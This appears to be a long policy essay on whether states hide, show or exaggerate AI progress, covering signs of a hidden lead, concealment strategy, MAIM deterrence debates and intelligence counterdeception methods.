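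The papers revealed much less about the model's other abilities. OpenAI chose which problems to set and which answers to publish, and outsiders could not give the model their own problems. They could check the mathematics, but that took time. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Computers had checked about 42% of the main results. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that an independent group of mathematicians whom OpenAI had consulted asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that researchers cannot use.

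Later in October the company announced that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Outsiders could not check the result at all, because the company held back the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it. Mathematicians complained that such secrecy risked creating an illusion of progress, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Nothing suggests that the proof is a bluff, but a developer or government that wanted to exaggerate its progress could make the same kind of announcement, and rivals would have to judge it mainly on reputation.

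In November Mills reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought some of their companies' models were too powerful to release safely. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* recounts that one of those models was a version of Claude with which an Anthropic mathematician had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. Anthropic responded that it might slow or hold back releases even when that was costly, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases.

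These were commercial and safety decisions by private companies, and there is no evidence that the US government used them to deceive anybody. OpenAI advertised its hidden model, which a state trying to conceal a lead would not do. But the effect on a foreign analyst is similar, because she cannot test the best American models and has to guess how far ahead they are. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposed that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for 90 days. He was extending a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days that did not require a release. If governments enforced Patel's rule across the industry, it would also keep rival states better informed.

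### DeepSeek's R1

Most of what surprised people about DeepSeek's R1 model was already public. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model surprised them, as did many leading AI developers, according to a Cipher Brief article that AI Frontiers quotes. But DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 on 20 November 2024. On 26 December it published V3, the model on which it built R1, along with a technical report that gave the number of chips, the hours of training and the cost. It released R1 and a paper about its training on 20 January 2025, and Nvidia's shares did not collapse until 27 January. An intelligence service could have seen R1 coming without a spy if somebody there had read DeepSeek's papers and recognised their importance.

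The famous figure of about $6 million came from the V3 report. DeepSeek had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about eight weeks, or 2.79 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek explained in the report that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. In September 2025, DeepSeek wrote in Nature that turning V3 into R1 had cost a further $294,000.

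Many commentators nevertheless compared DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure with the entire budgets of American companies. Caddell calls it manipulation when a true figure creates a false impression, but DeepSeek had stated next to the number what it excluded, so the mistake was mostly the commentators' own.

The argument over DeepSeek's chips is harder to settle, because the company has never published a full inventory. Nvidia designed the H800 as a slower version of the H100 that met American export rules, and could legally sell it to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund called High-Flyer, bought about 10,000 older A100 chips before the restrictions began. In the Nature article, DeepSeek acknowledged that it owned A100s and had used them for preparatory experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's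 generation, including the versions made for China. The US House's select committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had built its models at least partly on restricted chips, according to The Cipher Brief. Even if DeepSeek owned 50,000 chips, the V3 figure could still be true, because the company could have used only 2,048 of them for that run.

No hidden Chinese lead has come to light since then. R1 briefly matched the best American model on Stanford's measure in February 2025, but no Chinese model has reached the top of Epoch AI's index. When DeepSeek released V4, it acknowledged being roughly three to six months behind. Companies have a commercial reason to play down such a gap, so the admission is fairly credible, although a state that wanted its companies to look weak would welcome it.

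AI Frontiers treats R1 as evidence that good algorithms can partly substitute for chips. This seems right, but the substitution has limits. Ahmed reported in November 2026 that Zhipu had allegedly delayed its releases because it could not get enough advanced chips. Qian links American fears of a secret Chinese advantage to a lingering "DeepSeek shock". An official who underestimated DeepSeek in 2024 has good reason to be more careful, but R1 is weak evidence for a secret program because its developer published almost everything about it.

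### When silence is evidence

Georgy Flyorov, who inferred an American bomb project from missing papers in 1942, noticed they were missing because he had expected replies to his own work. Two years earlier he and a colleague had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, and had published the finding in an American journal. While serving in the Soviet air force, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. Nobody had, and he concluded correctly that the silence was deliberate. American physicists had begun withholding fission papers in 1940, at first by voluntary agreement.

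The missing papers could show that a secret project probably existed, but not how far it had gone or what kind of bomb it would produce. Soviet leaders already had better evidence. In the autumn of 1941, their agents in London had sent them a British report that judged a uranium bomb feasible. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Soviet spies eventually passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the bomb. Two spies independently supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, and the second copy reassured Moscow that the first was not American disinformation. This mattered to the Soviet scientists who copied the design for their first bomb, exploded in 1949, because they feared execution if the test failed.

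The US government ended much of the silence itself on 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, when it published a detailed official account of the project, the Smyth Report. Officials hoped that a single approved account would stop tens of thousands of former employees from telling their own versions. Soviet engineers used the report as a general guide. The historian Michael Gordin argues that they could also learn from what it left out, because a method's omission suggested that it probably did not work.

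Silence is useful evidence of a secret project only if people would otherwise be talking. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst in 1942 thought there was a 10% chance of a secret bomb project. She would expect leading physicists to stop publishing 90% of the time if there was one, and 5% of the time if there was not. Once they stopped, her estimate should rise to 67%, because 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045) ≈ 0.67. Now suppose an analyst today starts from the same 10% and watches a leading American AI company. She would expect it to keep its methods to itself 90% of the time if there was a secret project, but also about 80% of the time if there was not. Its silence should raise her estimate only to 11%. Silence is almost uninformative now because AI companies often keep their methods private anyway.

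A company's silence is still informative where publication is normal. If DeepSeek, which has published the weights of its main models, stopped doing so, foreign analysts would want to know why. The company might want to charge for access, be following a government order, or have a model worth hiding. The export controls that Beijing proposed in October would make these reasons harder to tell apart. If every Chinese company had to stop publishing its best weights on the same day, no single company's silence would point to a secret project. A general rule of secrecy can therefore protect a covert project better than secrecy about the project alone. But rivals would know that the government had imposed the rule and would wonder why.

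According to the study of nuclear espionage, spies can copy documents but cannot easily copy a good researcher's sense of which ideas will work. A state would need some of that judgement to build a rival's next model, but to learn how good the current model is, it would need the test results. Spying is therefore probably more useful for measuring a lead than for closing it, unless the spies can steal the weights.

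### What would betray a hidden lead

Leaks are the most direct sign. People who work at a leading laboratory usually know where the frontier is "months before anyone else", according to a researcher whom Willison quoted in 2025, and any of them could leak it. If 2,000 people know about a hidden model and each has a 0.1% chance per year of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one talks within a year is 86%. With 100 people, it is about 10%. Qian writes that DeepSeek had one-twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, so on this count a small Chinese company could keep a secret much more easily. Leaks about ability are also hard to verify. An employee who tells a reporter that a model is frighteningly good may be right, but he may also want to slow the company down or raise its value.

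Staff movements provide weaker evidence. Qian cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, an average loss of a little over 2% a year. If a dozen specialists in the same technique left within a few months and then disappeared from conferences, analysts would have reason to look for a project that had recruited them. The return of a few famous researchers would mean much less, because companies in both countries constantly hire each other's staff. Staff movements are also better evidence of where a state is putting its effort than of whether that effort has succeeded.

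Unusual scientific results are more direct evidence of a model's ability. American companies have already revealed several unreleased models through mathematical results, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports advances by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including one from an unreleased research model. A state that wanted to hide a model would not announce such results, but its scientists might be unable to resist publishing them under their own names. An institute with an ordinary record would look suspicious if it suddenly solved several old problems in different fields. Mathematics is an especially good place to look, because a correct proof is hard to fake and readers can check it without access to the model. However, a disciplined state could stop publication, as American physicists did in 1940.

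Cyber operations can expose a model against its owner's wishes. Business Today writes that Axios linked unreleased models to the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so some outsiders encountered these systems by accident before they could use them. A victim may be unable to tell a model's work from a skilled team's, so analysts would learn more from a pattern of attacks than from one clever break-in. Such a pattern might be previously unknown software flaws appearing in attacks on many unrelated systems within a few weeks.

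The most reliable sign of a hidden model is probably its use. If a state gave the model to its armed forces, thousands of people would know what it could do. If it gave the model to its companies, their products would improve and foreign customers would notice. The state could reveal less by confining the model to AI research in a single laboratory, and AI Frontiers warns that rapid progress could outrun any rival's ability to observe it. But the laboratory would need compute for the research, and if any of the gains reached the country's public models, those models would improve faster than expected from its known chips and staff. Distillation and theft can produce the same pattern, so an analyst would still have to find out whether the country was hiding a better model of its own or copying somebody else's.

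## When does a state gain by hiding its AI progress, and when by showing or exaggerating it?

If a country's developers have a better model than its rivals realise, its government can keep the model secret, demonstrate it, or exaggerate what it can do. The best choice depends mainly on how the rivals would respond.

### Reasons to hide, show or exaggerate

A state's most urgent reason to hide its AI progress is fear of attack. A rival that believed the state was about to gain a decisive advantage might try to wreck the program before it was finished. Or it might just spend more on its own program, as the US did after Khrushchev boasted about his missiles. A state that buys its chips abroad also has a reason to look weak, because foreign governments may tighten their export rules if they think it is catching up. Hiding a model also preserves surprise, which matters most for cyberattacks.

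But a secret capability cannot deter anyone. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the US attacks, but has not told the Americans. Green and Long (2017) use the film in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* to explain why governments sometimes need to disclose their secrets.

Showing progress can also influence people outside the rival's government. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, describes peacetime competition as a contest to sway voters, allies and hostile leaders, who tend to side with likely winners. A country that seems to lead in AI can attract foreign engineers, investors and customers. It also has more bargaining power, because a rival will offer more in return for restraint from a state near the frontier than from one far behind.

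Exaggeration can bring the same benefits for a while. Holmes, who teaches at the US Naval War College, recalls that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck in plain view, while American ships stored better missiles inside the hull and looked less impressive. A developer can similarly make a model look more capable than it is by tuning it to benchmark tests. Outsiders can test a released model, so an exaggeration about one may not last long, but a claim about an unreleased model can stand for months. If rivals expose the exaggeration, they will be slower to believe the state when it tells the truth.

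### Conceal or reveal?

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) set out when a state should disclose a clandestine capability, one that may stop working once a rival learns about it. For example, a technique for breaking into a rival's computers stops working once the rival repairs the flaw it exploits.

Whether a state should hide or reveal a capability depends partly on how easily the state could replace it and how easily the rival could counter it. A state should hide a capability that it cannot replace and that the rival could quickly counter. It can reveal one if it has other ways to do the same job and the rival would need years to respond. The choice is harder when a capability is irreplaceable but difficult to counter, or replaceable but easy to counter.

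According to East German intelligence sources, in the early 1980s the US developed a program called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear weapons. Green and Long think the US kept it secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weakness it exploited fairly easily. By contrast, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the US published intercepted Soviet radio messages to prove that Moscow was lying about the attack. This revealed that the Americans could hear those messages, but the US had other sources, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

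The US became more open about its ability to track Soviet submarines as officials grew more confident that the Soviets could not counter it. Long explains in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast, that the US guarded this ability closely in the 1960s because it gave unique warning of a Soviet attack and seemed easy to counter. A spy ring led by John Walker of the US Navy then revealed it to the Soviets, who built longer-range missiles and moved their submarines closer to home, where they could protect them. By the 1980s the US had recovered some of the ability and thought the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines, so American admirals discussed it openly before Congress. A former official said they wanted the Soviets to see "the mountain" of American industrial strength and decide it was too high to climb.

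Green and Long think revealing a capability is most useful in long peacetime competitions. In a major war, a state will use what it has. In a crisis, it might make a rival back down by revealing a capability, but the rival can repair its weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later. In peacetime, the state has time to turn the rival's caution into a lasting political gain, or to steer the rival's military spending. Thomas Mahnken, an American strategist, adds in *Selective Disclosure* (2020) that a state can provoke a rival into spending on defences against something the rival only partly understands.

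A state can also show what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the US let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were hard to detect on radar, while reportedly feeding them false details about the technology. But learning that something is possible can itself help a rival. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth, but it thought that what the Soviets knew had helped them anticipate the threat and possibly helped them focus their research.

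The evidence for this theory comes mostly from a few American cases, and other explanations fit some of them. Holmes points out that Soviet leaders had long preferred to keep their submarines near home and that better missiles let them do so. The Walker spies may therefore have hastened a change the Soviets would have made anyway.

### A cyber capability and a research lead

A state with an AI model that finds software flaws has to decide separately whether to reveal the flaws and whether to reveal the model. It has a clear reason to hide each flaw, because a rival can repair it in days once it knows where to look. The model is harder to counter, because a rival that sees proof of its abilities learns that its own systems are vulnerable but not where. The rival would have to search all of its software, probably with a weaker model, and then repair the flaws it found across thousands of organisations.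 A state might therefore disclose a few flaws it can spare, to make the threat credible, and keep the rest secret.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but restricted access to it for safety reasons. Within months, a Chinese model reportedly matched Mythos Preview's skill at building tools to break into computer systems, so a state that revealed a similar model would have little time to gain politically from doing so.

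A general lead in AI research is harder to classify, because the rival's options depend on what produced the lead. If it came from a better training method, the rival could copy the method as soon as it learned it, and even knowing that such a method existed would help. The state should then hide how it got ahead, and perhaps that it is ahead. If the lead came from having far more chips, the rival would need years to build the factories to match it, so the state would lose little by showing its data centres. The US is in this position, because it has far more AI computing power than China. A Chinese lead would probably depend more on better methods, so China would have a stronger reason to hide it.

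But a display of overwhelming strength may not make a rival give up. The Soviets could accept that the Americans might find their submarines, because they still had other nuclear weapons. A government that expected to fall permanently behind in AI, however, might attack while it still could.

### When to use a hidden resource

A state that has hidden something must decide when to use it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this decision for ways of exploiting a weakness in a target's computers. Using one may expose it, but if the attacker waits too long, the target may repair the weakness anyway.

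Each year, the owner knows the current stakes but not the future ones. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, a resource's persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if it isn't used. Its stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work after being used. They also apply a discount rate, w, of about 0.9, because a gain next year is worth less than the same gain today. V is the value of having a working resource, including its possible future uses.

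If the owner uses the resource now, it gains the current stakes, s, and keeps a resource worth w × S × V on average. If it waits, it gains nothing now but keeps a resource worth w × P × V. It should therefore use the resource when

s ≥ w × (P − S) × V

The threshold for using a resource rises with the resource's value (V) and with the gap between its chance of surviving unused (P) and its chance of surviving use (S). Axelrod and Iliev do not write the rule in this form, but it follows from their equation for V. Because V itself depends on P and S, greater stealth, meaning a higher S, has two opposing effects. It makes the resource worth more, which raises the threshold, but it also narrows the gap, which lowers it. In their examples, the threshold falls overall.

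Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, and the resource has an 80% chance of surviving a year if unused and a 40% chance if used. The best policy is to use it whenever the stakes are 3 or more. This happens in four years out of six on average, with average stakes of 4.5, so V is (4/6 × 4.5) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8 + 4/6 × 0.9 × 0.4) = 3 / 0.52, or about 5.77. The threshold is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so stakes of 2 are slightly too low. The table compares this case with three others that use the same stakes.

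| Chance of surviving unused | Chance of surviving use | Value of the resource | Threshold | Use when the stakes are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 4.52 | 1.02 | 2 or more |
| 80% | 40% | 5.77 | 2.08 | 3 or more |
| 100% | 50% | 7.69 | 3.46 | 4 or more |
| 80% | 70% | 9.46 | 0.85 | 1 or more (always) |

Rare but very important events make it worth waiting longer. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner in the 80% and 40% case should wait for stakes of 8 or more. It would then act in three years out of six, rather than four out of six.

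Axelrod and Iliev think Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, fits the model. It relied on four previously unknown software flaws, and somebody might have found and repaired any of them, so it probably had low persistence. Its designers hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months, and the stakes were high. The model predicts that the attackers would use it quickly, and they apparently did.

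Axelrod and Iliev also think that China once acted too early and used up a lasting advantage in a small dispute. In September 2010, when it controlled 97% of the world's exports of rare earths, which electronics makers need, it cut off exports during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but Japan, the US and others then invested in production elsewhere. When China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, it still caused shortages abroad, so it had lost less of its advantage than Axelrod and Iliev expected.

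AI may push states to exploit secret software flaws sooner. Studies from the early 2010s found that other researchers rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws in two popular browsers within three years, so an attacker could usually wait without losing the advantage. If several countries have models that search the same software, they will find many of the same flaws, so a secret flaw will lose its value faster. Axelrod and Iliev made the same argument about the growing market in software flaws.

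The model fits a hidden research lead less well, because it assumes that the resource does not improve while it is hidden. If rivals are only a few months behind, the lead has low persistence, and the model implies that its owner has little reason to wait. But a state that used its best AI model to design better ones might see its lead grow each month, which would give it good reason to stay quiet. Axelrod and Iliev also warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be saving its best resources for something more important.

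### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed deterrence by sabotage, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, so its rivals would try to stop it before it got there. They might secretly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's computers or, at the extreme, bomb the building. If every state expected this, none would make an open bid for dominance.

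MAIM depends on intelligence more than nuclear deterrence does, because under mutual assured destruction a state retaliates after an attack that it can hardly miss, whereas under MAIM it must act beforehand, based on its judgement of how far the rival has got. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what such deterrence needs. The threatening state must draw clear red lines that it can monitor and communicate, and it must be able and willing to carry out the threat. The rival must also respond to penalties as expected. The paper treats how states would monitor each other's AI work as an unsolved problem.

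"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, suggests a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. This is sensible to fear, but it is one of the hardest activities to see from outside, because it could take place on computers a company already uses for ordinary research.

### Arnold's objection

Jason Ross Arnold argued in an August 2025 critique in AI Frontiers that poor observation would cause two opposite mistakes. The US might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what was really a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a new model design and let China reach superintelligence first. Since the second mistake could be irreversible, a frightened government might attack on thin evidence. Its rival, knowing this, might attack even earlier.

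In addition to the limits of counting chips and the risk of a sudden breakthrough, Arnold noted that research is spread across many companies and sites, including at least a dozen American laboratories. He also argued that the spying MAIM requires looks much like stealing secrets to get ahead, so it could start the conflict it was meant to prevent.

Arnold argued that it would be rational for China to release false information understating its progress, because it would want both to avoid sabotage and to win. The threat of sabotage therefore gives states a reason to hide their progress, even though the threat depends on rivals knowing about it.

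The rival described earlier, whose public models look a year behind, illustrates this. Suppose that a government would lose 100 units if the rival reached superintelligence first, and 20 units from retaliation if it sabotaged the rival. If sabotage always worked, the government would gain by attacking whenever it saw more than a 20% chance of being beaten. Suppose also that it assumes any rival level with the frontier would beat it. An analyst who thinks rivals are candid puts the chance of being beaten at 4.5%, and her government does nothing. If she thinks that level rivals always disguise themselves, she puts the chance at 30%, and her government attacks a rival that is probably behind. A state that really is behind can therefore be attacked because other states have disguised their progress.

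Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to Arnold and other critics the following month in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Both articles appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence instead of MAIM. They argue that rival states would fear each other's AI programs even if nobody had named the threat of sabotage, and that agreed escalation steps, continuing talks and inspections would make mistaken attacks less likely.

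They also think there will be time to notice a recursion, since most projections suggest it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They argue that cutting-edge data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that most laboratories have such lax security that capable states can access their information. On vague red lines, they note that the US deters attacks on its power grid without saying exactly which ones would trigger a nuclear response.

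Hendrycks and Khoja are right that states had reasons to hide AI work before anyone proposed MAIM, but their argument is stronger for large, visible projects than for secret progress in methods. They also argue that heavy security and a refusal to be transparent would give rivals ample confirmation that a state is hostile. That evidence is weak, because companies also protect their work from thieves and competitors, and a state that fears sabotage has a defensive reason to do the same. Secrecy would be stronger evidence of hostility if states had agreed to be transparent, but each state would have to trust its rivals not to use the information to plan an attack.

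### RAND's analyses

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published in March 2025, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, doubted both that states could observe their rivals well enough and that MAIM's threat of sabotage would work. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, they warned that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early. They also argued that the threat might not persuade a rival to stop, because it would lose its program whether it stopped or was sabotaged. If they are right, a determined state does best to continue in secret, which makes its progress harder to observe. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous research methods.

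*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published in September by RAND and a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, contains a disagreement about whether openness would make the race safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is a danger too, because competitors already neglect safety to stay ahead. Both could be right, since a state can publish more about its models without building them faster.

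James Fearon, another contributor to RAND's review of MAIM, doubts that AI could let a state safely attack a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons. If leaders agreed with him, they would have less reason to sabotage each other or hide their progress. But Karl Mueller, also a contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. He describes three ways to avert an attack on an AI program: protecting it (which can include concealing facilities), threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival. A state cannot easily combine concealment with reassurance, because a rival that finds one hidden facility will wonder about others.

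Military and civilian AI are often so alike that checking one would expose the other's secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe therefore propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that marks military systems, for example with distinct hardware. Rivals could then learn something about each other's military AI without full access to their industries. The marks would do little to stop a state that deliberately ran military work on civilian systems.

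RAND's later work proposes ways to reduce what a state could lose by misjudging a rival. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026), argue that the US should prepare to withstand a rival's advances in military AI, whoever leads. In the illustration above, a government that would lose 40 units by being beaten, instead of 100, would attack only if it saw more than a 50% chance of being beaten. It could therefore tolerate much more uncertainty about its rival. Preparing to withstand a rival's advances seems the most practical of the proposals, because a state can strengthen its own defences without relying on its rival's honesty. It does not help if the rival's lead would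 be as overwhelming as MAIM's proponents fear.

### Closed and open political systems

China would find it easier than the US to keep its companies' public statements consistent. Arnold notes that leading Chinese AI companies have close ties to the government, which they must assist on demand. Beijing can also order several companies at the same time to stop publishing. The US government can classify work it pays for, but it shares control of a private company's announcements with managers who want customers and publicity.

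Green and Long also see a problem in how the American government divides military secrets among restricted programs, because only a handful of very busy officials can see nearly all of them. They want a single committee to decide what to reveal and conceal. A similar committee for AI would also need to know what several competing companies had not yet released. Closed governments have a similar difficulty, as when Soviet officials gave Gorbachev a selective account of their biological weapons.

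In both the United States and China, an AI company that pretends to be weak may struggle to raise money, while one that exaggerates its progress may attract investment. American law punishes companies that deceive their shareholders, so an American company would take a legal risk by publishing false figures to support a government deception. Saying nothing would be safer. A Chinese company that depends on foreign customers also loses business by looking weak, though the state could make up some of the loss with contracts and cheap loans.

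Staff are probably the biggest difference. In the podcast from International Security, Long and Ernest Herold, a former NATO official, discuss how defence contractors are used to protecting secrets, but the technology industry prefers to share its work, and some Silicon Valley employees have refused to help the military. Herold thinks companies learn the rules quickly once they work for defence customers. Even so, an American engineer who disagrees with a deception can resign and speak to a reporter or a member of Congress, while a Chinese engineer who did the same would risk prison. China's government also faces fewer limits on watching its citizens, and Arnold thinks its laboratories are much harder for foreign spies to enter than American ones.

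A free press makes secrets harder to keep, but it can also make a government's denials more believable. Chinese censors can remove an awkward report, while American journalists often publish what officials would rather keep quiet, as the *New York Times* did in 1995 with India's preparations for a nuclear test. If the US said it had no secret AI project, foreigners would know that reporters and former employees could contradict it. The same denial from China would be less convincing, even if true, because nobody inside the country could safely expose a lie.

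A closed state can therefore hide its AI progress more easily than an open state, but has more difficulty showing it. This makes concealment attractive to China, but also makes it harder for China to reassure a frightened rival. China's advantage in hiding is smaller than it looks, because foreigners can test most of the leading Chinese models. Open states can also keep secrets when few people are involved, as India did before its 1998 nuclear tests.

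## How do analysts detect deception, and what happens when they suspect too much?

Counterdeception is intelligence officers' term for detecting deception. A service can fail at it by missing a deception or by seeing one that is not there. The US made both mistakes about Iraq within twelve years.

### Checking where evidence comes from

Analysts normally judge a source by how often it has been right. When a rival may be deceiving them, they must also ask how easily it could have fed them the report. MI5 built up its double agent Garbo's record with German intelligence by letting him send true reports too late to be useful, so the record was part of the deception. A rival can easily issue a false press statement, but to fake a data centre in satellite photographs, it would have to build something that looks like one.

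Comparing independent channels is the second safeguard. The analyst traces each report to its origin to confirm that the channels are independent, then looks for contradictions. Barton Whaley argued that an imitation always differs from the real thing in some respect, so a patient observer can find the difference. But genuine evidence also contains oddities, and an analyst who treats each of them as a sign of deception will always find something to suspect.

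Analysts can also ask what they should be able to see if a claim were true. In the early 1980s a US Air Force group studied two sites outside Moscow, near Chekhov and Sharapovo, which looked like research centres in satellite photographs. By comparing ten years of pictures and asking what did not fit, the group worked out that the sites were deep underground command posts for Soviet leaders in wartime. Bruce (2020), a retired officer who spent half his career on foreign deception, tells the story in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, published in the CIA's professional journal.

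### Testing competing explanations

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who studied why deception works, developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, which he described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists every reasonable explanation and the evidence, then checks each item of evidence against each explanation. She prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour, because a single item can support several explanations. She then asks how her conclusion would change if an important item were wrong or planted, and decides what future events would change her mind.

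In March 1990 a fire seemed to destroy a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in Libya, and American intelligence reported it. An analyst who had just taken the CIA's course on deception used the method to test the fire against other explanations and found that Libya had staged it. According to Bruce, the Libyans had painted burn marks on the walls, burned tyres to make smoke and sent ambulances to suggest casualties. The plant was intact and still making weapons.

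Suppose an analyst wants to know how advanced a rival country's AI is. The rival's public models are weaker than the best foreign ones. She considers three explanations: the rival is behind the frontier, it is level and hiding it, or it is ahead and hiding it. She has four pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Could the rival have arranged it? | Behind | Level and hiding it | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
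| Its public models trail by eight months | Easily | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| It has about a third of the leading country's compute | With great difficulty | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts strongly |
| Forty leading researchers have left their jobs and stopped publishing | Fairly easily | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Its government laboratories buy access to foreign models through resellers | Only if it knew that analysts could see the records | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts strongly |

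The public models are the evidence most people would mention first, but they fit all three explanations, so she can set them aside.

The compute estimate is harder to fake. It is evidence against the rival being level, though better training methods could make up for fewer chips, and stronger evidence against the rival being ahead. The missing researchers suggest a secret project, but they are only weak evidence against the rival being behind, because a country that is behind might start such a project to catch up. The purchases matter because a laboratory with a better model of its own would have little reason to pay for a foreign one.

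If the analyst counts a conflict with the evidence as one point and a strong conflict as two, "behind" has one point against it, "level and hiding it" has two, and "ahead" has four. She would conclude that the rival is probably behind and almost certainly not ahead.

She then checks how much her assessment depends on the purchases. The laboratories might be buying foreign models to measure them against a secret one, or to train their own models on the outputs. They might not know the secret model exists, just as most Soviet weapons scientists were kept ignorant of the overall program. Without the purchases, "behind" and "level and hiding it" are tied at one point each. So she should next find out what the laboratories do with the foreign models, which would tell her more than another set of benchmark scores.

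The points are crude and ignore how likely each explanation was at the start, so an analyst who wants a probability still needs Bayes' theorem. Little evidence shows that the method makes analysts more accurate. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave a probability problem to intelligence analysts who had just learned the method and to colleagues who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final estimates were slightly less accurate. The researchers improved accuracy much more by correcting mathematically inconsistent estimates and then averaging those of several analysts. The method is probably most useful as a record of reasoning, because a colleague can see which piece of evidence the conclusion depends on and challenge it.

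### Angleton and Team B

The CIA's early experience of looking for deception left many of its officers wary of the subject. James Angleton, who ran its counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, believed that Moscow was running an enormous plan to deceive the West. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in 1961, encouraged this belief. He also warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him, which made any defector who contradicted him look like proof that he was right. When another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964, the CIA suspected that he was a false defector and confined him for more than three years. It later accepted that he was genuine.

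In 1976 critics of the CIA claimed that it was underestimating the Soviet Union. George H. W. Bush, the agency's director, let panels of outside experts study the same secret evidence as its own analysts. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the best-known panel, usually called Team B, which examined Soviet strategic aims. Its organisers deliberately chose members who took a darker view of Moscow.

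Team B had a fair point when it argued that the CIA's analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did. That is close to the mistake the Jeremiah review found in 1998. The CIA had also predicted too few Soviet missiles for several years in the 1960s. But Team B's own forecasts were often worse. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was 235, according to Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote a history of the exercise.

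Team B's handling of missing evidence was a deeper problem. Navies mostly detect submarines by sound, and Team B looked for signs of a Soviet system that worked in some other way. It found none, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one that the US had not noticed, rather than concluding that the system probably did not exist. Analysts could use the same reasoning to argue for the existence of any Soviet weapon.

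The Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 1978 that the panel on Soviet aims had represented only one segment of expert opinion. Outside challengers can correct an assumption that a service's analysts share, but they also need to disagree with each other, or the service replaces its own bias with theirs.

### How the American discipline grew and declined

The US had studied foreign deception only occasionally before the 1980s. Bruce finds a naval study from 1946 and a single joint estimate from 1957. The subject became a priority under William Casey, who directed the CIA from 1981 to 1987 and had served in American wartime intelligence. President Ronald Reagan ordered an organised effort in 1983, partly because Soviet spies had revealed how American satellites worked, and Moscow could use that knowledge to fool the satellites.

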